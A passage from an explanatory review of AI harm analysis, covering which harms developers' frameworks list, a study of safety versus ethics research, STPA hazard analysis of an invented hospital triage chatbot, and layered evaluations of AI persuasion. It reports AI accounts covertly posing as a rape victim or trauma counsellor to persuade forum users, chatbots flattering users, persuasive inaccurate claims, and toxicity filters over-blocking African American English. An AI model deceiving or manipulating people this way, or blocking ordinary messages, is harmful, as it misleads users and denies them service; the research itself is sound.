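The treatment of persuasion shows how much a framework's coverage depends on who writes it. The first version of OpenAI's framework tracked persuasion, but in April 2025 the company removed it, saying that it would deal with the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who worries mainly about catastrophe, also objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He agreed that society would have to provide part of the answer to persuasive AI, but denied that this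 excused OpenAI. By the end of that year, Google DeepMind's framework covered harmful manipulation. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second document, which also covers harmful manipulation, to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union.

### What 69,290 conference papers cover

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) measured which harms researchers write about, using the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten leading conferences on machine learning, language technology and AI ethics. A language model assigned each paper to one of four classes: ethics, safety, reliability, or general machine learning. A second pass removed papers in which ethics or safety was only a side note, and coded the remaining 6,408 for methods, evidence and harms mentioned.

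The number of safety papers rose from 34 (0.5% of the total) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025, overtaking ethics papers for the first time. Only 11% of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none mentioned Black communities. Silva and Oduro interpret these results through the work of the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argues that Western thought treats one kind of person as representing all humanity. They conclude that the line between "catastrophe" and "bias" depends on who is harmed rather than how severe the harm is.

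Much of the gap between 11% and 78% comes from the definitions. Silva and Oduro define ethics research as research on harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, and count how many ethics abstracts mention harm to people or groups. They define safety as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and they do not count catastrophic risk on its own as social harm. They could therefore count an abstract about stopping a model from helping to start a pandemic as mentioning no harm to people. They also classify most research on social bias in language models as ethics, unless a paper treats it mainly as a safety problem.

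They chose the narrow definition of safety because developers' frameworks use it, and they acknowledge that this choice partly produces the finding that race research falls under ethics. Their checks could not remove the problem. A second language model agreed with the first on 85% of the social-harm labels, but it followed the same instructions.

The definitions also affect the growth figure. Silva and Oduro count research on attacks against language models as safety, but similar research on image classifiers as reliability. As researchers moved from image classifiers to language models, some similar work began to count as safety. This can't explain the whole rise, but the thirteenfold increase in share probably overstates the change in what researchers care about.

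Studies can differ widely in which papers they class as safety research. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) used a broader definition of safety than Silva and Oduro, including robustness and explainability. Among the 4,317 papers that appear in both studies, Silva and Oduro's labels matched the earlier study's for 81% of the papers it had classed as ethics but only 27% of those it had classed as safety.

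Other results depend less on the labels. Of 254 papers that focused on race, 55% appeared at three ethics conferences that published 2.5% of all the papers. The model also coded each abstract's vocabulary separately from its class, and by that coding three of the 254 described racial harm in the language of safety. These figures are good evidence that the two groups publish in different places and use different words. Roytburg and Miller found a similar separation among authors, where 83% of collaborations were within one camp. Even so, about half of the authors with two or more papers in their data had used terms from both fields.

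Critics argue that attention to extinction draws resources away from present harms. Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% of the total as these conferences grew, though the count doesn't measure funding or political attention. Only 28 safety papers, or 1.3%, dealt with biological risk, dangerous-capability testing, scheming or methods for controlling untrustworthy models. The conferences exclude much of that work, which often appears in company reports and preprints. But most published safety research is evidently about how models work and how to make them refuse harmful requests, rather than about catastrophe or discrimination.

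Developers use toxicity filters and some training methods to make models safer, but researchers found that these harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. Suppose a developer lists "the model produces abusive text" as the only loss. A stricter filter would then look like a pure improvement, even if it kept blocking ordinary messages from one group of users. The analysis would include that harm only if the developer also listed "people lose access to the service because of how they write".

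### The case for a short list

Developers have reasonable arguments for concentrating on a few harms. One is that some losses are irreversible. If a biased hiring tool does damage, people can discover it, compensate some of the victims and change the tool, but they cannot undo a pandemic. Another is that a safety team can do only a limited amount of work well. OpenAI says it sets a high bar so that the most severe risks receive attention in proportion to their size, and that other teams and safeguards deal with lesser harms.

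Developers also know things that nobody else does, since they may be the only people who can test what a model can do before its release. Companies need each other's cooperation too. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that one company's precautions are less effective if competitors do not take comparable ones, and rivals will find it easier to agree on three categories than on thirty.

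Roytburg and Miller also describe what they call the scoping argument. Engineers can write a test for whether a model gives instructions for making a nerve agent, but they find it much harder to turn a demand for justice or inclusion into something a training team can act on.

The argument from irreversibility is strong for pandemics, but it does not separate large harms from small ones as neatly as it seems to, because a single death from bad medical advice is also irreversible. Small risks add up when a service has many users. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million weekly users and its medical advice leads to grave injury for one in a million of them each week. That is 26,000 people a year, well above the "thousands" in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. OpenAI's criteria would probably still exclude this harm, because bad medical advice is not new.

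Knowing what a model can do qualifies a company to measure the model's abilities, but not to decide which outcomes other people should have to put up with. Some of the broader harms are also quite easy to measure. For example, a developer can count how often a filter blocks harmless messages in one dialect and compare the figure with that for another.

A short list of harms that can stop a release is therefore defensible, provided that someone keeps a longer one. Under OpenAI's framework, the company will not deploy a model above certain thresholds until its safeguards are sufficient. But a harm that other teams handle may receive plenty of work without ever delaying a launch. Silva and Oduro complain that most frameworks have no threshold at which unequal performance across racial groups requires a company to act. NVIDIA's is an exception, since discrimination at scale triggers a mandatory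 review by an independent ethics committee.

### What the public worries about

Recent American polls do not support the assumption that the public would put present harms ahead of speculative ones. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026 in which 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. An organisation that replaced its own list of harms with the public's would therefore have to keep extinction on it.

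The poll does not show that people would put extinction first either. Someone can be very concerned about human survival and even more concerned about losing a job, and a question about one threat cannot show which concern is greater. A national percentage can also hide a group that faces a danger most people don't. Polls are useful for finding out whether a loss belongs on the list but much less useful for ranking it.

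### Drawing up the list

Suppose a regional health service plans to offer patients a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. The service should first work out who could be hurt, including people who will not use the chatbot. This group includes patients, the relatives who look after them, pharmacists, emergency staff who will see the consequences of bad advice, and people who cannot use the chatbot and may face a slower telephone line. Some dangers will not occur to any of them, so the service also needs a specialist in deliberate poisoning and an engineer who can explain what happens if the chatbot gives everyone the same wrong answer on the same day. A developer of a general-purpose model has a harder job, because almost anyone could be affected. The developer could combine a random sample of the public with people from groups that have suffered documented harm.

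The organisers should ask people what outcomes they would find unacceptable before showing them any categories, and interview them individually before bringing them together, so that confident speakers do not settle the matter early. Many answers will describe causes. If a patient says "it makes things up", the interviewer asks what could happen next. Someone might take a dangerous dose, which is a hazard, and be seriously injured, which is a loss. The list should include the injury, because other causes could also lead to it.

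Ranking comes later, and only to decide where to work first. Suppose the organisers ask 100 people to name the two worst losses, and eight choose "people who write in a second language get worse advice". That loss comes last overall, but if only ten participants write in a second language and all eight votes came from them, it is the main worry of the people it would hurt. The organisers should therefore publish rankings by group as well as in total. Where reducing one loss increases another, as with the toxicity filter, they should describe the specific trade-off and ask people to choose, since almost everyone will say that both matter.

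Every list leaves something out, and the organisers should write down what and why. For the health service, the record might look like this.

| Loss that someone proposed | Reason for leaving it off | Who deals with it | When to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists lose their jobs | The health board decides staffing | Health board | The service cuts counter hours |
| Someone uses the chatbot to plan a poisoning | It repeats only what is in the packet leaflet | Developer of the model | The service adds web search or a stronger model |
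| People without internet access get worse care | The telephone line stays open; two patients disagreed | Access team | Telephone waiting times rise |

OpenAI's decision on persuasion meets part of this standard. The company announced the change, explained why, and said where the work would go. It also promised to review its categories periodically, but a fuller record would include the evidence that would lead it to restore persuasion as a category. The third row in the table records a disagreement, which matters if the minority turns out to be right. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) proposes formal channels for dissent before, during and after a group settles its values. People should be able to object to the questions, the ranking and, once they have seen the system in use, the finished list.

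Token participation is usually easy to detect from the documents. The organisers can compare the lists of harms from before and after the consultation and name the entries that changed because of what participants said. If there are none, either the first list was already very good or the organisers ignored the participants. Other warning signs are invitations sent after the launch date was fixed, one person speaking for a whole community, and participants who never saw the final version.

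The Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety illustrates what a serious exercise involves. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) reports that twelve people spent six weeks writing a 40-page background paper. More than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists then met in San Francisco in November 2024, where they matched harms to possible safeguards and looked for gaps in the available tools. The resulting research agenda informed a summit in France the following February.

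The participants came from companies, universities, campaign groups and government, a wider range than most developers consult. But they were still experts. The hosts chose the subject, open AI models, after organising a public letter in favour of openness. Judging by the published account, people harmed by AI systems had no comparable way to join the discussion. The field's remaining gaps, according to François and colleagues, include a lack of ways for the most affected communities to take part.

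## Mapping who controls what and finding unsafe actions

After listing the losses, the analyst has to work out how each one could happen and who could prevent it. Nancy Leveson, whose lessons Dobbe applied to AI, developed a theory of accidents called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) and a method for applying it called STPA.

### Accidents as a problem of control

Traditional safety engineering treats an accident as a chain of failures. For example, if a valve sticks, an operator misreads a gauge and a tank overflows, engineers fit a better valve or a second gauge. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) accepts that such chains still cause accidents but argues that other causes are becoming more important, largely because of software. Software does not wear out. When it contributes to an accident, it has usually done what its developers intended,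 but what they intended was unsafe where it ran.

STAMP treats safety as a problem of keeping a system within its constraints. Its basic unit is the control loop, in which a controller (a person, program or organisation) issues control actions to a process and gets feedback from it. The controller uses this feedback to update its process model, which is its picture of the process's state. An accident happens when the loops together let the system break a constraint.

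A control loop works only if its controller has a goal, the power to act, a way to observe the system it controls, and an accurate model of that system. Dobbe applies these conditions to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. The risk-scoring system influenced real decisions, but it used illegitimate inputs, did not model how a false accusation affects a family, and had no safeguard against making one.

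A wrong model can cause an accident even when everyone acts sensibly. In 2014, operators at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands were restarting a reactor after maintenance. They warmed it with ethylbenzene, which operators and designers alike believed could not react with the catalyst pellets inside. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated them. The two reacted and produced gas. An automatic system then closed the route to the flare to keep liquid out of it, which also trapped the gas. The reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect the hot spots, and the operators, who thought it was warming too slowly, added heat until it exploded.

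No safety device had failed. The operators' decision to add heat made sense given the information they had, so telling them to be more careful would have done little. Leveson suggests a check that would have alerted the company whenever the catalyst changed. Similar reactions had occurred at other Shell sites without an explosion, and she asks why the hazard analysts at Moerdijk did not use that knowledge.

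### A hospital chatbot in four steps

STPA turns the theory into a procedure. According to Leveson's *STPA Handbook*, the procedure can reveal problems early in development that engineers previously discovered only in operation. An invented example shows how it works.

Patients describe their symptoms to a chatbot in a hospital's app. The chatbot is a general-purpose model with the hospital's instructions added. It suggests one of four levels of urgency: call an ambulance, come in today, book an appointment this week, or look after yourself at home. About 400 patients use it each day. Under the hospital's policy, clinicians review the suggestions and can change them.

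In the first step, the analyst sets out the losses and hazards. Staff and patients have agreed on three losses. A patient dies or suffers serious harm that earlier care would have prevented, one group of patients regularly gets worse care than others, or private medical details reach people who should not have them. The analyst derives three hazards:

- A patient who needs urgent care is waiting at home, and nobody who could step in knows.
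- More people with minor complaints arrive at the emergency department than its staff can sort in time.
- People outside the care team can read patients' conversations.

A wrong answer from the chatbot is not on this list of hazards. It is one possible cause of the first hazard, but a patient who ignores a correct answer could face the same hazard. A wrong answer also does no harm if a clinician corrects it in time.

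The second step is the control structure.

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Approves the service; suspends it | Annual report, incident reports |
| Developer | Releases a new model version; restricts what the model says about medicine | Usage figures, complaints from business customers |
| Hospital | Writes the chatbot's instructions; runs the service at set hours; staffs the review queue | Number of conversations, patients' complaints |
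| Clinician | Changes a suggested level; phones the patient | The review queue |
| Chatbot | Asks follow-up questions; suggests a level | What the patient types |
| Patient | Goes for care | Symptoms, the chatbot's suggestion |

There are 12 control actions. The hospital and the developer control the chatbot, but it also has its own row because many patients will do what it suggests. The feedback column already shows that nobody routinely learns what happened to the patients who stayed at home.

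In the third step, the analyst asks how each control action could create a hazard. STPA lists four ways: the action is missing when the situation calls for it; it is wrong for the situation; it comes too early, too late or out of order; or it stops too soon or goes on too long.

| What goes wrong | Chatbot asks follow-up questions | Clinician changes the suggested level |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Suggests a level without asking about other illnesses | Leaves "book an appointment" in place for a patient who is having a heart attack |
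| Wrong | Asks leading questions, such as "It's only mild, isn't it?" | Lowers the level for a patient who needs an ambulance |
| Mistimed | Asks about past operations before checking for signs of a stroke | Raises the level four hours later |
| Wrong length | Stops after two questions, or asks for ten minutes while a stroke gets worse | Does not apply |

The last way applies only to actions that continue for some time. Six of the 12 do: the regulator's approval, its suspension, the developer's restrictions, running the service, staffing the queue and asking follow-up questions. That gives 6 × 4 + 6 × 3 = 42 candidates. The analyst then removes any that cannot lead to a hazard, which leaves most of them. For example, the analyst removes the case where the regulator never approves the service, because patients would keep phoning the hospital.

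A complete entry names the controller, the action, the way it goes wrong, the circumstances and the hazard. For example, the clinician does not change the suggested level when the chatbot has told a patient with a heart attack to book an appointment this week, so the patient waits at home and nobody knows they need urgent care.

The fourth step looks for the causes. Picture a 58-year-old woman with diabetes who writes late one evening that she feels sick, is very tired and has an aching jaw. She has no chest pain, and some heart attacks cause none. The chatbot suggests an appointment this week. The four conditions help the analyst to ask why the clinician might leave that suggestion alone:

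- Goal: a manager has asked clinicians to keep down the number of emergency visits.
- Power: the clinician can change the level in the app, but the patient has gone to bed and the hospital has no phone number for her.
- Observation: the queue shows only the conversations that the chatbot rated "ambulance" or "today". The hospital set it up this way because its clinicians had no time to read all 400.
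- Model: the clinician believes that the chatbot asks everyone about diabetes. It did so until the developer released a new version last month.

The third cause is the most serious. If the queue contains 120 conversations a day, clinicians never see the other 280, which include every patient the chatbot wrongly reassured, so they can correct false alarms but not missed emergencies. The hospital's statistics might look encouraging, since they would show clinicians correcting the chatbot every day.

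The analyst turns this into a requirement that a clinician review, within 15 minutes, every conversation in which the patient mentions a symptom on the hospital's list of warning signs, whatever level the chatbot suggested. A word search, separate from the chatbot, can find these conversations. If it finds 60 a day among the 280 and each takes three minutes to review, this adds three hours of work. Some patients will describe a warning sign in words that the search misses, so clinicians also read a random tenth of the remaining 220, which takes about another hour.

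The head of emergency medicine owns the requirement. Leveson distinguishes a controller's responsibility from its authority (the control actions it can take) and its accountability, which depends partly on feedback. If the head of emergency medicine cannot assign four more hours of clinicians' time a day, the requirement has the wrong owner, and the analyst should name whoever can. To hold the owner accountable, the hospital's chief executive receives a monthly count of late reviews. The fourth cause needs a separate requirement. The hospital's purchasing manager adds a contract term requiring the developer to give notice of new versions, so that staff can test them before use.

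These requirements create new control actions, such as keeping the list of warning signs up to date. The analyst adds them to the map and repeats the steps.

### Applications to real AI systems

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to three AI systems. The first is a statistical model in the Netherlands that warns doctors when a premature baby may be developing sepsis. The second is a Canadian algorithm for insulin pumps that learns to adjust a patient's dose with no person approving it. The third is the kind of text-to-image tool that artists use to draft storyboards. The analysis produced three control diagrams for each system.

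The sepsis case shows why a map can change even when the software does not. The alarm is one piece of information among several if doctors may ignore it, but it becomes a controller if the hospital requires them to act on it. The hospital chatbot would also become a controller if reception staff refused to book urgent appointments for patients with a low rating.

The analysis also found hazards that tests of a single component would miss. The sepsis model could pass an accuracy audit, and a doctor could still make the wrong diagnosis by misreading an imperfect alarm or trusting it too much. Across the three cases, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon often found no feedback between the people who assembled a dataset and those who later trained a model on it. They added a type of cause that traditional STPA does not usually consider, in which retraining, updates or wider use change what a system can do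 faster than its safeguards are adapted.

One researcher led all three analyses and checked the results against the literature and with experts. The study did not compare STPA with another method on these systems or track whether the hazards occurred. The study is good evidence that the concepts fit AI, but weaker evidence that using them prevents harm.

STPA could also bring structure to work that AI developers do less formally. In *STPA & AI Control*, Mylius says developers' safety frameworks give little detail about any structured process for checking that an analysis covers everything important. He applies STPA to a developer's controls on its own AI. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) use STPA to list causes of loss of control, but leave open whether it would work for AI with general human-level abilities.

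### Comparisons with older methods

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with the parts of a system or the steps of a process. The analyst lists how each could fail and what would follow, then scores the severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, often from 1 to 10, and multiplies the three scores to get a priority number. Fault tree analysis instead starts with an unwanted event and traces the combinations of causes that could produce it.

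Khlaaf considers both unsuitable for AI because they come from hardware engineering, where parts fail at random and engineers can measure how often. Software failures are systematic and persist until somebody changes the design. For the hospital chatbot, FMEA would probably produce an entry for "suggests too low a level". It would be less likely to reveal the problem with the review queue, because the queue works as the hospital configured it.

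In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) interviewed eight developers and evaluators and held workshops with 15 artists, then applied FMEA and STPA to text-to-image tools at three stages.

| Stage | Failure modes from FMEA | Unsafe control actions from STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with filters in a product | 14 | 16 |
| A filmmaker using the product | 11 | 9 |
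| Total | 47 | 47 |

Each analysis of one stage took the lead author 10 to 12 hours, so the totals do not favour either method. Both methods identified the risk that a filter for non-English text might remove new English words. Such words often come from marginalised groups, so the tool could serve artists from those groups badly. Only STPA identified problems between teams. The responsible AI team might send its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use, and the product team might never see the results from the filter that screens finished images.

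Rismani and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept. None of them had ten years' experience in safety engineering, and the lists are not exhaustive. The same person led both analyses, so ideas from one may have influenced the other.

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) trained 21 students and divided them into three groups. The groups looked for software safety requirements in a train door controller, an anti-lock brake and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each group used a different method for each system.

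| Method | Share of all the requirements found | Share of the types of requirement | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA took about a quarter longer than FMEA and yielded about a third more requirements. The first column adds up to 100% because it gives each method's share of the combined output, and nobody knew how many requirements there were to find. The STPA groups used nearly all of their two-hour sessions, so they might have found more requirements with more time. With only nine sessions, one unusually able group could also have affected the results.

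Other comparisons have had mixed results. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applied both methods to a system that brakes a car before a collision and got similar results. Leveson reports a 2022 study of a fertiliser plant in which one expert team used HAZOP, the guide-word method from the process industries, and another used STPA. The HAZOP team recommended 436 actions but did not identify a missing valve cutoff that contributed to a hydrogen fire after the plant opened. The STPA team did not know about the fire either, but it identified the problem with less than half as many people and in less than half the time.

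The fertiliser study is more informative than a count of hazards because it tested both methods against an event that had really happened. But it covers only one plant, and Leveson, who reported it, invented STPA. She calls for more comparisons, including of cost. She also complains that many published studies compare experienced HAZOP teams with STPA beginners, which would help explain why STPA looks slow in some studies and quick in this one.

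Google has tried STPA on online services, where the loss is usually an outage. Mylius describes a pilot in which two Google engineers used it on service reliability. In a USENIX article, Google's reliability engineers say they have adopted STAMP and report growing success at finding problems before they cause outages. Two Google engineers explain in the podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein* that the company is adapting pure STPA to make it more practical for commercial software. Google's continued investment is a good sign, but these are its own accounts, and it is hard to prove that an outage would have happened without a fix.

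FMEA has one practical advantage over STPA, which is that a team can use its priority numbers to decide where to start. STPA doesn't estimate likelihood, so a team with 42 candidates has to rank them some other way. But FMEA's numbers can be misleading, since a score for how often an unfamiliar AI failure will occur may be little better than a guess.

### How the analysis goes wrong

Two competent analysts can produce different maps of the same system. One might stop at the hospital, while the other includes the health ministry that limits its budget. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon acknowledge that analysts' values and assumptions affect the results, and that an analyst can leave out the social parts of a system. They suggest that several people with different backgrounds do the analysis and compare what they find.

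The overlap between two analysts' lists gives a rough estimate of how many unsafe actions both have missed. If one analyst finds 30 unsafe actions, another finds 24, and 18 appear on both lists, they have found 36 between them. The second analyst found 18 of the first one's 30, or 60%. If the second analyst also found 60% of all unsafe actions, the total is 24 ÷ 0.6 = 40, and about four remain. The estimate is too low if both analysts tend to miss the same actions, which is likely if they trained together.

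A map can also show the written rules instead of what people do. At Moerdijk, Shell did not always follow its written safety management system, and it assigned operators to the restart who lacked the qualifications its own safety report required. Dutch inspectors mostly checked that the right documents existed and made a few spot checks on whether staff used them. A control structure drawn from those documents would have shown working control loops at every level.

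In *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026) ask workshop participants to draw a control structure from a written primer for on-call engineers. This is a sensible way to learn, but an analyst of a real system also has to see how people work. At the hospital, the analyst would need to sit with the clinicians on a night shift, ask when they last raised a suggested level, and check the answer against the logs. Under the policy, clinicians review the chatbot's suggestions, but anyone who watched the queue for an hour would notice that most of them never reach it.

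STPA describes every relationship as control and feedback, so it handles shared decisions and informal influence poorly. For example, the map may correctly show that a junior doctor has the authority to contradict a senior colleague, but not that the doctor hesitates to use it.

The most dangerous mistake is to treat a finished analysis as proof that the system is safe. Leveson explains that when the analysis comes late, changing the design is so expensive that everyone has a reason not to find serious problems. She cites the British military aircraft Nimrod, which crashed near Kandahar in 2006. The accident report concluded that the safety work had concentrated on showing that the aircraft was safe instead of looking for features that might make it unsafe. If the hospital's analyst discovered the problem with the queue a week before launch, fixing it would delay the launch and take four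 more hours of staff time a day, and somebody would probably propose fixing it later.

Even a thorough analysis goes out of date, as the tests on Shell's catalyst did. Leveson recommends recording the assumptions behind the design and watching for signs that they no longer hold. For the hospital, these assumptions would include the model version and the number of conversations. If conversations rise from 400 to 600 a day, the extra reviews will take about six hours instead of four, and without more staff the hospital will miss the 15-minute limit.

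### Language models as hazard analysts

Much of STPA consists of working through long tables, an obvious job for a language model. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for this. A model drafts the losses, hazards and control structure from a description of the system. The software then creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action, and the model must either fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. For the hospital chatbot, the tool would create 48 slots, including the six that the analyst left out because the action does not last. In tests with models from five vendors, it listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system.

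The tool runs eight automatic tests for faults such as vague wording, missing links and references to standards that it cannot verify. A second model can repeat the analysis for comparison. The software keeps a log for checking later whether anyone has altered a prompt or an answer. It also blocks users from creating a PDF or emailing the report while errors remain, unless an engineer overrides the block and gives a written reason.

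An early comparison of two models' analyses reported total disagreement because the models had given the same controllers different names. Tetteh and colleagues then matched entries by the words they shared, but this still missed a lot of agreement, and matching by meaning gave rates 43 to 61 percentage points higher. A team that asks several models for a second opinion should therefore check how its software decides that two hazards are the same.

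The tool also performed better with stronger models. When it analysed its own design, a pair of leading models recovered all eight of the rules that its designers had derived for governing such tools, while a weaker pair recovered three. Tetteh and colleagues also report that an earlier improvement in coverage disappeared when they repeated the experiment with fixed settings. Work by other groups includes *SAFARI* (2026), an industrial benchmark for hazard analysis with language models, and *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026), which presents a framework for medical devices.

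The automatic tests mainly check the form of an analysis. They can reject an untestable requirement such as "the system should be safe", but they cannot detect a controller that the model left out. The table's completeness depends on the map, which the model drafts freely. If the hospital's description says that clinicians review the chatbot's suggestions, the model will probably draw a working review loop even if the review fails in practice, and all 48 slots in the table will contain the mistake. A sensible division of labour is for people to observe the system and correct the map before the model fills in the table, and then to decide which entries matter.

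## Testing the model, its use by people and its effects on society

The hospital's analyst worked out on paper that clinicians would never see most of the patients the chatbot wrongly reassured. The map could not show how often the chatbot wrongly reassures patients, how many of them act on the reassurance, or whether heart-attack patients across the region now arrive later. Each of these questions needs a different kind of test.

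In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind sort such tests into three layers: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. They borrowed Leveson's point that context determines whether an ability causes harm, and each layer adds more context.

### What each layer measures

Tests at the capability layer examine the AI system and its parts, including its training data and filters. Evaluators use benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule), ask people to judge outputs, or try to make the system fail. The hospital could give its chatbot 1,000 written cases with known answers and count how many it rates as less urgent than they are. Once somebody has written the cases, running them again on a new version takes little time or money. Human judges are slower and more expensive, and the material they read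 can harm them.

A capability score cannot show what people will do with a model's answers, and it may not even measure what its name suggests. Weidinger and colleagues describe a test of harmful stereotyping that relied on word associations, some as innocuous as "Norwegian" and "salmon".

Tests at the human interaction layer need human participants. Evaluators run behavioural experiments, watch people use a product, or monitor its use after release. At the hospital, they might ask volunteers to describe a scripted illness and then say what they would do next. Some volunteers would leave out the diabetes, which the written cases always mention. These studies require money, consent and time, and some effects take months to develop. The results apply only to the people, product and model version in the study.

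The systemic layer covers effects on institutions, the economy and the natural environment. Evaluators study these effects through pilots and staged releases, impact assessments, and forecasts or simulations. An effect too small to notice in one conversation may be visible at this layer, but its cause is hard to establish because so many other things change at the same time. Before release, evaluators have only forecasts and experience with comparable technologies.

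The layers are not a sequence, and Weidinger and colleagues expect evaluators to work on all of them at once.

### Where the gaps are

Weidinger and colleagues also collected every evaluation of generative AI's social and ethical risks that they and their reviewers knew of by October 2023. Most were capability tests, and evaluations of human interaction and systemic impact were rare. Three quarters assessed text, four evaluations assessed audio, and none assessed video.

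The evaluations were also spread unevenly across types of harm. Of the 83 that covered representation harms, such as stereotyping, 60 covered only text and 17% covered the association between binary gender and occupation. Few evaluations in the collection covered leaks of private or dangerous information, threats to people's autonomy, or socioeconomic and environmental harm. The collection depended on what one group knew, so it probably missed some work, but it is unlikely to have missed a large body of research on systemic effects.

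Later surveys do not repeat this count, so nobody can say exactly how far the balance has shifted. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) audits 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 post-release sources, mostly by outsiders. It covers seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental cost and the working conditions of people who label data. Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it was declining on bias and environmental impact. Outsiders covered bias and harmful content more broadly and rigorously, but they cannot measure a developer's energy use or what it pays its data workers. In interviews, developers said they give such reporting low priority unless it helps sell the product or meets a legal requirement.

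Reuel and colleagues limited their audit to the model because effects on people and society depend on the deployment. That was reasonable for a study of developers' reports, but it means the gap they found is in model testing, the best-covered layer.

Human studies are still unusual, though they are more common than in 2023 and include large experiments on emotional reliance and on chatbots that flatter their users. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Researchers in every discipline wanted more evidence about people, but most lacked time, funding or access to participants. Technical researchers tended to value human studies less than the others did. Researchers who volunteer for a survey about human research probably favor it more than average, so resistance in the field may be greater than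 the survey found.

The American standards agency NIST has tried to make such studies routine through its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe its pilot, in which five organisations submitted seven applications for three tasks: a meal planner, a route finder, and a chatbot about television that should not reveal plots. Evaluators tested the models, attacked the applications and then observed people using them. They combined annotated conversations and users' questionnaires in "measurement trees", which NIST (2025) presents as a transparent way to summarise different kinds of data. Seven applications are too few to reveal much about AI products in general, and the main result is a procedure that others can copy. NIST issued a planning manual for it in September 2026. ARIA covers the human interaction layer, but a controlled trial of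 an application such as a meal planner cannot measure effects on society.

### Persuasion in a single conversation

Political persuasion is the best case for comparing the layers, because researchers have studied it at all three.

In an OpenAI capability test, GPT-4o wrote arguments like those on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. Contractors' ratings placed them at about the 78th percentile of human arguments, according to *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026). Researchers in Zurich then ran GPT-4o accounts on the forum itself without telling anyone. These accounts changed minds at about the 98th percentile of users, and some posed as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. The two percentiles measure different things, so the gap between them proves little. The false identities are more informative, because rating the quality of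 written arguments would not have revealed that tactic.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied the human interaction layer with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of the four experiments, participants rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in rating with the change after a non-political chat with an AI.

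| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | Further points by which AI beat them |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers chosen at random | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, while canvassers raised them by about 7 pence. Linch objects that such small sums may predict little about ordinary giving.

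The experiments also showed that the AI won because it wrote more, and faster. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under these limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell when a partner was making things up.

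These findings suggest controls that a benchmark would not, such as limiting message length during political campaigns. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested another control, telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them, on 60 British policy positions where AI was known to persuade well. This reduced the chatbot's effect on every position by an estimated 2 points or more.

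Such evidence is expensive. Paid preparation and per-conversation bonuses for the 56 debaters came to about £22,000, not counting prizes, wages for the conversations or payments to the people they were trying to persuade. It also goes out of date, because a result for one model is a poor guide to another. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found that Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

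### Persuasion over weeks and across an electorate

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later. AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

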